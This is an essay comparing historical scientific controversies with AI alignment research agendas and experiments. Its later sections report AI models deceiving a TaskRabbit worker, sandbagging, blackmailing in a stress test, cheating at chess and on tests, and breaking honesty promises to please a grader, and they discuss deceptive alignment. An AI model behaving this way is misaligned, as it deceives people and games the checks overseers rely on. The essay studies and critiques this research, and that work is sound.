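In 1966 the psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to Washoe, an infant chimpanzee. An earlier attempt to teach a chimpanzee to speak had produced four words in seven years, but Washoe learned 132 signs. When she saw a swan, she signed "water" and then "bird", which looked like a new phrase for an unfamiliar animal. Other researchers reported similar successes, and in 1978 Francine Patterson, who had taught a gorilla called Koko, declared that language was "no longer the exclusive domain of man".

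The claim that apes could form sentences needed evidence that they followed rules of grammar. With minor exceptions, the Gardners had not recorded the order of Washoe's signs, so "more tickle" and "tickle more" counted as the same combination. No one had properly ruled out simpler explanations, either. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how enthusiasm protected the idea. The press loved it, and the researchers stood to gain enormous fame if they succeeded. They were also close to their animals. The Gardners raised Washoe like a child, and Patterson called herself Koko's mother.

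Herbert Terrace of Columbia University began by believing that apes could learn language, and he hoped to take his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to Africa as an interpreter. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) analysed more than 19,000 of Nim's sign combinations, and at first the results seemed to support this belief. Nim put "more" before another sign 974 times and after it only 124 times. A habit of putting certain signs first or last could not explain his combinations. When Terrace and colleagues used such habits to predict the frequency of each two-sign pair, the correlation with the actual frequencies was 0.0036.

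Videotapes reversed the conclusion by showing that Nim's teachers had prompted most of his utterances with signs of their own just beforehand. Unlike a child's, his utterances also did not get longer on average over 19 months. Longer ones mostly added repetition, as in "play me Nim". The longest was 16 signs requesting an orange. Someone had asked Washoe what she saw before she signed about the swan, so she may simply have named the water and then the bird.

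Funders withdrew after Terrace published his results, thirteen years after the Gardners began. Any of the ape researchers could have run the test earlier by filming a session and checking whether the ape or the trainer signed first, whereas geologists in 1920 had no way to survey the ocean floor. When a group goes years without making such an easy check, outsiders have a good reason for suspicion that doesn't depend on the idea itself.

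Summerfield and colleagues say the excitement "came to naught", which is too strong. According to Science News' *A ‘talking’ ape’s death signals the end of an era*, a bonobo called Kanzi later mastered more than 300 symbols and understood spoken English. He began learning by watching his adoptive mother's lessons. Kanzi mostly made requests, and he did not show that apes have human grammar, but researchers who worked with such animals concluded that apes have some capacity for language. Concern for the animals' welfare also helped to end these experiments. Although the strong claim failed, the weaker one changed the questions people ask, and scientists now study how wild apes combine their calls.

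### The comparison with research on AI scheming

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute told this story because they saw similar habits in research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They complained that much of the evidence was anecdotal, that many studies lacked hypotheses and control conditions, that nobody had a clear theory of what counted as scheming, and that researchers described results in exaggerated terms.

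GPT-4 had human help in the widely repeated anecdote that it hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test meant to block bots. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. In a well-known study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers instructed them to, which is also what one would expect of a model that simply follows instructions. In other experiments, a model has to choose between a goal it must reach "at all costs" and an order to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless control in which someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also says that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, its inconsistency about shutting down is not evidence of a wish to survive.

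They leave open the possibility that models can scheme, and give reasons to expect it. For example, badly specified rewards often produce unwanted behaviour, and training data is full of human schemes. They also accept some of the results. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program, and they think this justifies saying that it often cheated.

In an online reply, an alignment researcher who had helped to start this line of work welcomed the criticism and agreed with much of it. But the researcher argued that the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. To learn how likely a model is to misbehave, researchers need controls, because it is easy to get a model to do almost anything by instructing it to. To learn whether a model can carry out a complicated deception, one clear demonstration may be enough. Controls matter least when the aim is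 to find exceptions to a claim such as "this model always follows its specification", because a single counterexample refutes it. This Popperian point is sound, but it supports only the modest conclusion that the behaviour is possible.

The same researcher rejected the complaint about language, arguing that if a model plays a character, it makes sense to describe that character's beliefs and aims, and that the character users normally meet is the one that matters for safety. Another participant added that nobody can define deception without mentioning beliefs, since deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself. Another objection in the reply was that the study in which models blackmailed an employee was prominently described as a stress test, but Summerfield and colleagues wrote as if this had been "admitted" in its supplementary material.

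Later work took up several of the criticisms. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) lists the lack of hypotheses and the confusion of capability with propensity among the limitations of scheming experiments. It proposes tracking incidents outside the laboratory. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) measures how often AI agents break a stated policy to take a useful shortcut in realistic settings, and what makes them do it. It treats role-play as a possible confounder, because a model in an obviously fictional scene may only be playing a part.

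The comparison with apes therefore helps in criticizing methods, but it is a poor guide to the answer. Missing controls left the ape question open for years, and only Terrace's data counted against the claim that apes could form sentences. AI researchers can run the same scenario a thousand times with one sentence changed, which no trainer could do with a chimpanzee, so they should be able to discover such mistakes sooner and have less excuse for omitting a control.

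### Ulcers and strings

Doctors in the early 1980s mostly blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. The Australians Robin Warren and Barry Marshall claimed that a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, was a major cause. They first grew it in 1982, and in 1984 they reported finding it in all 13 of their patients with ulcers of the duodenum, just below the stomach. They still had to show that the bacteria came before the disease, and explain how anything could live in stomach acid. Marshall drank a culture and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. Their idea needed little protection, because ordinary hospital patients supplied the evidence and the experiments were cheap. In a trial published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and in 21% of those who no longer had them. An expert panel of the US National Institutes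 of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994, twelve years after the first culture.

The bacterial explanation of stomach ulcers succeeded quickly after 1982, but research on it had begun decades earlier. In 1940 two American doctors reported spiral bacteria in more than a third of the stomachs they examined. In 1954 Eddy Palmer looked for them in samples from more than 1,000 patients and found none, probably because he did not use the silver stain that shows them best. Most researchers then dropped the idea, which may have delayed progress by nearly thirty years. Šešelja and Straßer have argued that the idea was still worth pursuing in the 1950s.

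Physicists still do not know whether string theory is correct. In 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz proposed that a theory of tiny vibrating strings, first devised for nuclear forces, could describe gravity together with the other forces. More than fifty years later, no experiment has tested its distinctive claims, which mostly concern energies far beyond what any collider can reach. A large community with university posts and grants still works on it.

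The philosopher Richard Dawid has defended physicists' confidence in string theory with three arguments that need no direct test. Physicists have searched hard for an alternative and have not found one. The theory has explained things it was not designed to explain. Earlier theories in particle physics with similar virtues, such as the one that predicted the Higgs boson, turned out to be right.

Critics answer that alternatives exist, such as loop quantum gravity, and that few people look for others when most of the jobs are in string theory. In Mayo's terms, a search is a severe test only if it would probably have found a rival if one existed. The physicist Carlo Rovelli, who works on loop quantum gravity, accepts that scientists use arguments like Dawid's to decide what to work on, but objects to calling them confirmation. This is Laudan's distinction between pursuit and acceptance, and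 under it Dawid has a reasonable case for pursuing string theory but not for believing it. The appeal to earlier successes is the weakest part of Dawid's argument, because a fair record has to include failures too. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the particles predicted by supersymmetry, partly because the theory was so elegant, but it has found none.

### Why remembered cases mislead

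Most of the cases people cite in these debates are ideas that experts mocked but that later turned out to be right. Common examples are continental drift, the bacterial cause of ulcers, the prediction of Neptune and Prout's hypothesis. People less often cite failures such as the predicted planet Vulcan and Joseph Weber's claimed detection of gravitational waves, and they never cite thousands of other failed ideas because nobody wrote their history.

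Like Shimi's examples, such cases don't show a funder how often unpromising ideas succeed. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 new ideas are good, and that experts ridicule 80% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. They then ridicule 16 good ideas and 588 bad ones, so a ridiculed idea has a 16/604 chance of being good, or about 2.6%, compared with 2% for new ideas overall. A historian who looks only at the 16 will overestimate how strongly ridicule indicates a good idea.

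Philosophers have built this bias into some of their methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos proposed judging theories of scientific rationality by how much of "great science" they make rational. This test rewards a theory for treating successful ideas leniently, but does not penalise it for treating failed ideas the same way.

The six cases here can't settle the question either, because all of them are famous, but they do suggest signs to look for. Independent people could check du Toit's rocks and Marshall's patients, while the ape researchers left an easy check undone. Supporters of drift and of neural networks could also say what their ideas lacked, which was a force for drift and a training method for neural networks. But we already know how these cases turned out, and many failed ideas may have shown the same signs.

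A better sample would start with ideas as they stood on some past date, regardless of what happened to them later. Researchers might take every proposal that a funding agency received in 1985, including the ones it rejected. Readers who don't know the outcomes would score each proposal for signs such as a named obstacle or an independent source of evidence. The researchers would then follow all of the ideas for thirty years, using a definition of success fixed in advance because ideas change as they succeed. Wegener, for example, was right that continents move but wrong that they plough through the ocean floor.

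Testing whether an early sign predicts an idea's success would require a large sample. If 4% of ideas with the sign succeed and 2% of those without it do, a study needs about 1,100 ideas in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 10% and 2%, about 135 in each group would be enough. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan's study of novel articles was large enough and did not select articles by their success, but it covered only published work and measured citations rather than whether the articles were right.

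Even a complete archive might not show whether an unfunded idea was bad, because an idea has little chance of succeeding if nobody funds it. Continental drift made little progress in the 1940s largely because almost nobody was working on it. To reduce this problem, a funder could choose at random among proposals that its reviewers rank about equally, as some agencies already do, and include a few that the reviewers ranked low. After a decade or two, the funder would know how many of the low-ranked ideas had done as well as the rest.

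## How mathematics-first alignment agendas have fared

Agent foundations, natural abstractions and singular learning theory are alignment agendas that called for years of mathematical work before anyone could test them on real AI systems. Each now has a record to compare with its founders' promises. Lakatos asked whether programmes of definitions and proofs solve any problems besides those they created, and that question is a better test of these agendas than a count of successful predictions.

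### What MIRI set out to do

MIRI turned to full-time technical research in 2013, and Soares and Fallenstein (2014) laid out its programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Their core claim was that where mistakes can cost lives, certain theoretical insights have to come before the application. If engineers built a smarter-than-human system by trial and error and got it to work without knowing why, they would have little reason to trust it in untested situations.

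Soares and Fallenstein used computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described chess as a search through a tree of possible moves. The full tree is far too big to search, but a programmer who understands it can explain why a shortcut should work. MIRI wanted that kind of understanding of general intelligence.

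Its researchers chose problems that seemed solvable and that few other people were studying. They asked how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself, how it can trust a successor more intelligent than it is, and whether its designers can make it "corrigible", meaning that it lets them correct it. They were open to revising the list of problems and the idealised models, but not the claim that theory must come first. Soares and Fallenstein promised only that solutions would make aligned systems easier to build later, and accepted that the work might prove irrelevant.

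### Logical induction

The agenda's best-known result concerns ordinary doubt about mathematics. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π can reasonably think there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, and a statement can't be less probable than another that implies it. A reasoner who followed the theory perfectly would therefore have to be certain about the digit before calculating it.

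*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day a theorem prover releases more proved sentences, and the reasoner sets new prices. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably fast ("efficiently computable"). A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter conference version, calls the prices a logical inductor if no such trader exploits them.

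Suppose the reasoner always priced a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader could sell one share for each new digit, collect 30 cents, and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, gaining about 20 cents a share indefinitely. To stop this, the reasoner has to move the price towards 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable way of setting such prices exists. Their algorithm pools a growing collection of traders, limits what each can lose, and finds prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing. They also proved that a logical inductor's probabilities become consistent in the limit and that it often learns a pattern long before it could check each case. They acknowledged that the algorithm wastes computing power, has no method for choosing which questions to work on, and comes with guarantees that mostly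 apply only after an impractically long time.

The result does well on Lakatos's question because the problem predates MIRI. The statistician I. J. Good discussed it in 1950, as did Ian Hacking and L. J. Savage in 1967. It is harder to say how much a solution contributes to alignment, though a funder had already tried to assess this.

### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and eight academics reviewed the four that had been written up. The fifth, logical induction, was still unpublished, so only two people reviewed it, after hearing a presentation. A programme officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make advanced AI safer.

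With one clear exception, reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading AI systems all use deep learning, so the advisers were at least considering the relevant scenario.

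MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they had too little time for discussion. If so, the review was not a severe test, and a poor result was only weak evidence against the agenda. But by the same argument, outsiders would have almost no way to discover that the agenda was failing. Open Philanthropy said it saw no compelling alternative.

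It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead. It was unsure of its verdict because few people were qualified to judge the work and the adviser who had thought about the subject longest was the most optimistic. It also valued having some researchers who expected standard methods to fail.

A year later, one outstanding machine learning researcher reviewed logical induction very favourably. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant from Open Philanthropy of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance because of its advisers' arguments, but it thought the case for a "nontrivial chance" of great value had become much stronger. In Laudan's terms, it was funding the pursuit of the research without accepting it. The weakness of this decision is that it depended so much on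 one researcher's review.

### Secret research and its failure

MIRI had meanwhile widened its approach. In 2016 it gave about half its research time to an agenda on machine learning (*New paper*, 2016). In 2017 it began another line of work, which soon became its largest. MIRI wanted to find new foundations for AI, in place of the gradient descent that trains neural networks, so that people could understand how a system reasons.

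In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), executive director Nate Soares announced that MIRI would keep most results private unless it decided to release them. He worried that an insight about alignment might also help someone build dangerous AI sooner. Researchers also reported that they thought more freely in private. Soares doubted that half-formed ideas would be much use to others. He gave the example of Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could safely leave unread until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

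Soares measured progress by "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but no longer confuses a good student. He admitted that outsiders would have to judge this progress mostly from abstract arguments rather than demonstrations. He also expected secrecy to make it harder to hire people, get scientific feedback and show donors whether the work deserved support.

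MIRI therefore gave up much of what makes patience with an idea defensible, because outsiders could not see what to criticise.

Soares wrote in 2018 that none of those involved expected the research to end soon. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, he wrote that it had "largely failed". He could not tell whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. This is Duhem's problem again, and because the work was private, nobody else could help solve it. MIRI spent just over $7.4 million that year, and Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million.

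MIRI deserves credit for admitting this plainly after less than four years rather than blaming one auxiliary hypothesis after another. The admission did not apply to the older agenda, whose researchers were still publishing. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" describe agency without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism" deals with reasoners that have not considered the true explanation of what they observe.

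### The 2021 dispute about experiments

In November 2021 Adam Shimi posted an angry comment on the Alignment Forum accusing MIRI's leaders of contempt for experimental work. He said they dismissed everyone who tried to align systems built with present methods, yet had never given a good argument that this was impossible. He also said he kept having to reassure anxious newcomers that they did not need to master decision theory. He later apologised for his tone and for presenting impressions as facts, but still thought the issues mattered.

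A MIRI employee replied that someone can think little of most alignment work on machine learning without thinking little of experiments. Richard Ngo thought the two sides had different problems in mind. He compared Yudkowsky to someone who wants to cure ageing and keeps meeting people who have radiotherapy treatments for cancer.

Another researcher made the dispute something people could bet on by predicting that MIRI's staff would find almost any experimental result less informative about alignment than the researcher did. One test case was whether larger models cope better or worse with data unlike their training data. Experts had disagreed about this, and the researcher had guessed wrong, so the result seemed informative. Yudkowsky replied that neither answer had any clear relevance to alignment. He already expected very advanced systems to carry their abilities into new situations, and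 feared that their good behaviour would carry over less well.

Yudkowsky did express interest in an experiment by Redwood Research, an alignment organisation that was training a model to avoid violence in stories. He wanted to know what the model would learn in place of the intended concept, so his position was open to some evidence. But anyone who considers nearly all available experiments irrelevant will have few chances to discover a mistake, and so should be less confident.

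### MIRI's turn to policy and the people who carried on

By the end of 2023, MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It also wrote that the field had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". It made policy and communication its main work, to seek an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed and argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed the new priority.

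The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June. MIRI (2024) praised the team's work but explained that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected significant results in time. This was a judgement about pace and did not show that the team was working on the wrong problems. Abram Demski, who lost his post, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he was taking a break from worrying about money to get back to his research.

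Others have continued the work on a small scale. In *Announcing*, Iliad invited about 35 people to a conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in a series. Iliad also planned a broader meeting that August on the mathematics of alignment, for more than 100 people. Alex Altair leads Dovetail, which trains new researchers. In *Agent foundations*, he explains that he studies agents, a real phenomenon, almost exclusively with mathematics, and that this is why outsiders often misunderstand the field. A critic replied that without experiments nobody can tell whether the definitions fit any real agent.

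Ten years of work produced one theorem that answered an old question from outside the field, and several problem statements that other people adopted. Alignment researchers of all kinds now discuss corrigibility, and Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with an early and detailed description of the problem of aligning an AI's values. This is a better record than Lakatos ascribed to Carnap's followers, but it is still far from MIRI's goal of giving engineers enough theory to know why a powerful system would behave well.

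### Wentworth's natural abstractions

In 2021 John Wentworth proposed that in most physical systems only a small summary of the details matters far away, that everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many different kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same ones. He built his agenda on examples like a litre of air, which contains more than 10²² molecules. Someone across the room can learn almost nothing about any one molecule, because collisions quickly scramble the details, but can much more easily find out the air's temperature and pressure.

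The core of Wentworth's agenda is the claim that different minds converge on many of the same concepts. If he is right, an advanced AI will already have many of ours, and researchers can look for them inside it without defining them from scratch. He hoped to develop a tool for measuring these concepts, which he compared to a thermometer. The mathematical definition of a "natural" concept belongs to the agenda's protective belt, and Wentworth has changed it several times.

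His early "telephone theorem" describes information passing along a chain of variables, as in the children's game. Each step can lose information about the start but cannot add any. In the limit of a very long chain, any information that survives is contained in quantities that stay the same from one link to the next.

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner separated what Wentworth had proved from what he hoped was true. His theorems described probability distributions, and none of them showed that a learning system would pick out the surviving quantities, let alone that people and AI systems would pick the same ones. The theorems applied to infinite limits, while real concepts come from finite systems, and they depended on how the mathematician had divided the world into variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner found few experiments and little engagement with existing research, and doubted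 that the results would help much with alignment even if the hypothesis was true. They also wrote out parts of the mathematics more rigorously, which made the criticism useful to the people it was aimed at.

Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell have since developed the idea of a natural latent, which answers some of this. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world. A hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

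- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

If we flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500, then the bias is approximately a natural latent. Once we know the bias, we learn nothing about one half from the other, and we can estimate the bias from either half to within about two percentage points. If we flip the coin only twice, the bias is not even approximately a natural latent, because we learn little about it from one flip.

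Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Alice uses a variable Λ that satisfies redundancy, and Bob uses a different variable, M, that satisfies mediation.

1. By redundancy, Λ = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g.
2. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once Bob knows M, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too.
3. Two independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary. Once Bob knows M, only one value of Λ is possible.

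Bob's variable therefore contains everything in Alice's. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob can translate between them. Wentworth and Lorell also proved versions that need the conditions to hold only approximately, and published the theory as a paper in 2025.

The theorem is much closer to a claim about minds than the earlier results were, and it applies to finite systems. But the proof assumes that Alice and Bob agree in their predictions and have divided the world into the same X₁ and X₂. Whether a trained network's concepts satisfy either condition is an empirical question, and the thermometer would need a method for answering it, which the theorem does not supply.

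### Evidence that AI models converge

Some of the best evidence for convergence comes from outside the agenda. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", that AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality. Using captioned pictures, they found each picture's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model, then counted how many matched. More capable language models matched vision models more closely, although the two had learned from different kinds of data.

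The agreement was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh and colleagues said they did not know whether the gap was noise or a real difference. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores because of their size alone. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared, but models still agreed about which items are close neighbours.

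This gives Wentworth modest support. He expected convergence before Huh and colleagues measured it, but someone could also have expected it just because the models are similar networks trained on similar human data. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare systems with very different training, or check whether what the models share is a natural latent.

### Singular learning theory

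The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and others later adopted the theory for alignment, and Hoogland helped found a research group, Timaeus, to pursue it.

The core claim of alignment research based on singular learning theory is that the geometry of the loss landscape around a network's weights reflects the network's internal structure, so a change in that geometry during training can be a sign that the network has learned to work in a new way. Researchers hope to use these changes to notice when a model acquires a dangerous mechanism. They also assume, subject to revision, that ordinary training is similar enough to the idealised Bayesian learning in Watanabe's theorems, and that they can measure the geometry of large networks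 accurately.

The theory supplied something to measure almost at once. A network's loss is a number for how badly it predicts. Take a trained network, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is higher by at most ε. For small ε, leaving aside a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. Consider a model with two weights, x and y, and its best setting at zero. If the loss is x² + y², the settings within ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is x², the second weight makes no difference. The settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. A lower coefficient means that more of the possible changes to the weights leave the network's performance intact, and in this sense the network is simpler.

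Watanabe showed that a Bayesian learner with n examples prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the loss per example. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a coefficient 50 lower. The learner prefers the simpler one until 0.01n exceeds 50 ln n, which happens at about 54,500 examples, and then switches to the more accurate one. The theory therefore predicts sudden changes in what a model has learned, though ordinary training need not follow the same rule.

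Edmund Lau and colleagues estimated the coefficient by randomly varying the weights near their trained values and measuring how much the loss rose. They checked the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, which are simple enough that mathematicians can calculate the coefficient exactly. Physicists check gravitational-wave detectors in a similar way, using pulses of known energy. Neither MIRI nor Wentworth had a comparable check.

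In 2024 Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient in a language model with about three million parameters over 50,000 training steps. They divided the training into five stages at turning points in the curve, at roughly 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 steps, and examined what the model had learned in each. It learned common pairs of words first, then longer phrases. In the third and fourth stages it built the parts of an "induction" mechanism, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. These stages were hard to see in the loss alone.

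The match is encouraging, but a small model learns something new in almost any stretch of training, so a researcher who looks for a change in each stage will probably find one. In 2025 George Wang and colleagues presented a more demanding follow-up, which measured the coefficient separately for each of the model's 16 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Heads that did similar jobs had similar coefficient curves, and the team used the measurements to find a circuit nobody had described before. In early 2026 Andrew Gordon and colleagues applied a related measure to a 14-million-parameter model and found 510 interpretable groups of words in context, about half of which matched features from sparse autoencoders.

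The alignment researcher Joar Skalse criticised the theory in 2023 for not explaining why neural networks generalise well. In his view, it shows that a learner favours solutions with low coefficients, but not that these solutions match the kinds of pattern found in the real world. This gap is serious if the aim is to predict how a model will behave in new situations. Murfet and Will Troiani have since tried to connect the coefficient to the structure of computer programs, but extending such a connection from idealised programs to large language models would take much more work.

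Singular learning theory has the best recent record of the three agendas on Lakatos's question. Researchers at Timaeus and elsewhere reported in 2025 that the coefficient closely tracks how far a model can be compressed, which matters to engineers who want smaller models. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests the coefficient as one of the quantities to track in its list of research questions. The comparison is unfair to the other two agendas, however, because Watanabe had spent years on the mathematics before anyone applied it to alignment, while MIRI and Wentworth had to develop much of theirs as they went.

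UK AISI wants to know what distinguishes training runs that produce harmless tool use from runs that may produce deception. Distinguishing these runs is much harder than telling apart the attention heads of a three-million-parameter model, and the coefficient has not yet been shown to do it.

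## How two vague alignment ideas became testable

The fear that a trained model might deceive people goes back to a loosely stated idea from 2019 that training can give a system goals other than the one it was meant to learn. At about the same time, researchers studying image models suggested that neural networks store many features as overlapping directions. Both ideas have since led to experiments, but only after researchers changed them. Lakatos would ask whether each change led to successful new predictions.

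### From inner goals to a misplaced coin

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the idea about goals its usual form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They compared training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them wanting many other things. Training might likewise produce a "mesa-optimiser", a network that searches for plans that score well on some objective. That objective could agree with the training objective on every training example and differ elsewhere. Inner alignment means making the two match, and outer alignment means choosing a training objective that matches what people intend. In the worst case, deceptive alignment, the network knows it is in training and behaves well so that training won't change its objective.

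Critics complained that the central terms were undefined. Hubinger and colleagues had defined an optimiser as a system that searches using an "explicitly represented" objective, but nobody could say what it takes for millions of weights to represent an objective explicitly, or which calculations count as search. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected in 2019 that people might not be optimisers by this definition either. He also proposed an experiment that didn't require settling these questions. An agent earns reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Keys are scarce in training and plentiful in the test. An agent that has come to value keys for their own sake will keep collecting them when it has no use for them.

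In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues ran this experiment and several like it. The best known uses CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Moving the coin in only 2% of the training levels made this much less common.

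Langosco and colleagues kept the claim that a system can competently pursue something other than what earned it reward, and dropped the claim about internal search. Their prediction was risky because the agent might have wandered aimlessly in the unfamiliar levels, which would have shown poor skill rather than a different goal. But a habit of moving right would produce the same behaviour as a goal of reaching the wall, so we can infer little from the result about what is inside the network.

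### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Developers can separate the coin from the wall by moving the coin, but it is much harder to separate what they want from the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. A model that aims at this approval behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so more varied training may not correct it.

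Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, measured this by changing the model's beliefs. They generated thousands of artificial memos, news articles and textbook passages about what the grader prefers, and trained the model further on them. They didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt because capable models can recognise that as a test.

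Their first method failed. They had built three models with known aims: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described only one authority's preference, each model's behaviour shifted by about the same amount regardless of which authority it was. For example, the model built to please the leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style.

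The team therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader G prefers style f and the developer D prefers the opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses f, the measure is

Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D opposes it) − logit R(D prefers f, G opposes it),

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. On short programming tasks, this version picked out the right authority for all three models.

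Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. They began with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more strongly, while their choices in conflicts between other authorities changed little. In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. The table gives the share of promises broken, with Δ calculated from the two rates.

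| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Swapping the beliefs therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the earlier version and about 68 in the later one. The later version already broke most of its promises before it read any documents, so it changed mainly by becoming honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In a separate experiment, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards what the grader rewarded by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after other training had taught it to cheat on tests.

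The trend may not be general. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reported trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. A defender could reply that Olmo 3 had too little reinforcement learning for the effect to appear. That would be a proper revision if the defender also predicted how much more training would produce it.

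### Predicting which traits will spread

Højmark and colleagues measure a trait after training has changed it. Other researchers want to predict the change. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adapts the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose an update to the model multiplies the frequency of each possible response by a factor w, which averages 1, and z measures how strongly the response shows some trait. Then

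change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

The covariance is the selection term. Suppose half of a model's responses mention the grader. If an update makes those responses 10% more frequent and the others 10% less frequent, the share that mention the grader rises from 50% to 55%, even if nobody meant to reward mentioning it. The last term, transmission, covers changes in how strongly the same response shows the trait.

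The equation is true by definition, so no experiment can refute it. The claim that experiments can test is that a trait's correlation with reward early in training predicts what happens to the trait later. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tests this on features that a sparse autoencoder found at a model's twelfth layer. Training could change only the layers after that, which removed the transmission term. Over 20 updates on school mathematics problems, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which it moved, but the distance and path varied between features.

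Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for identifying the training pressures that make misaligned traits more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, had led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very unlikely and still dominate if training was varied enough.

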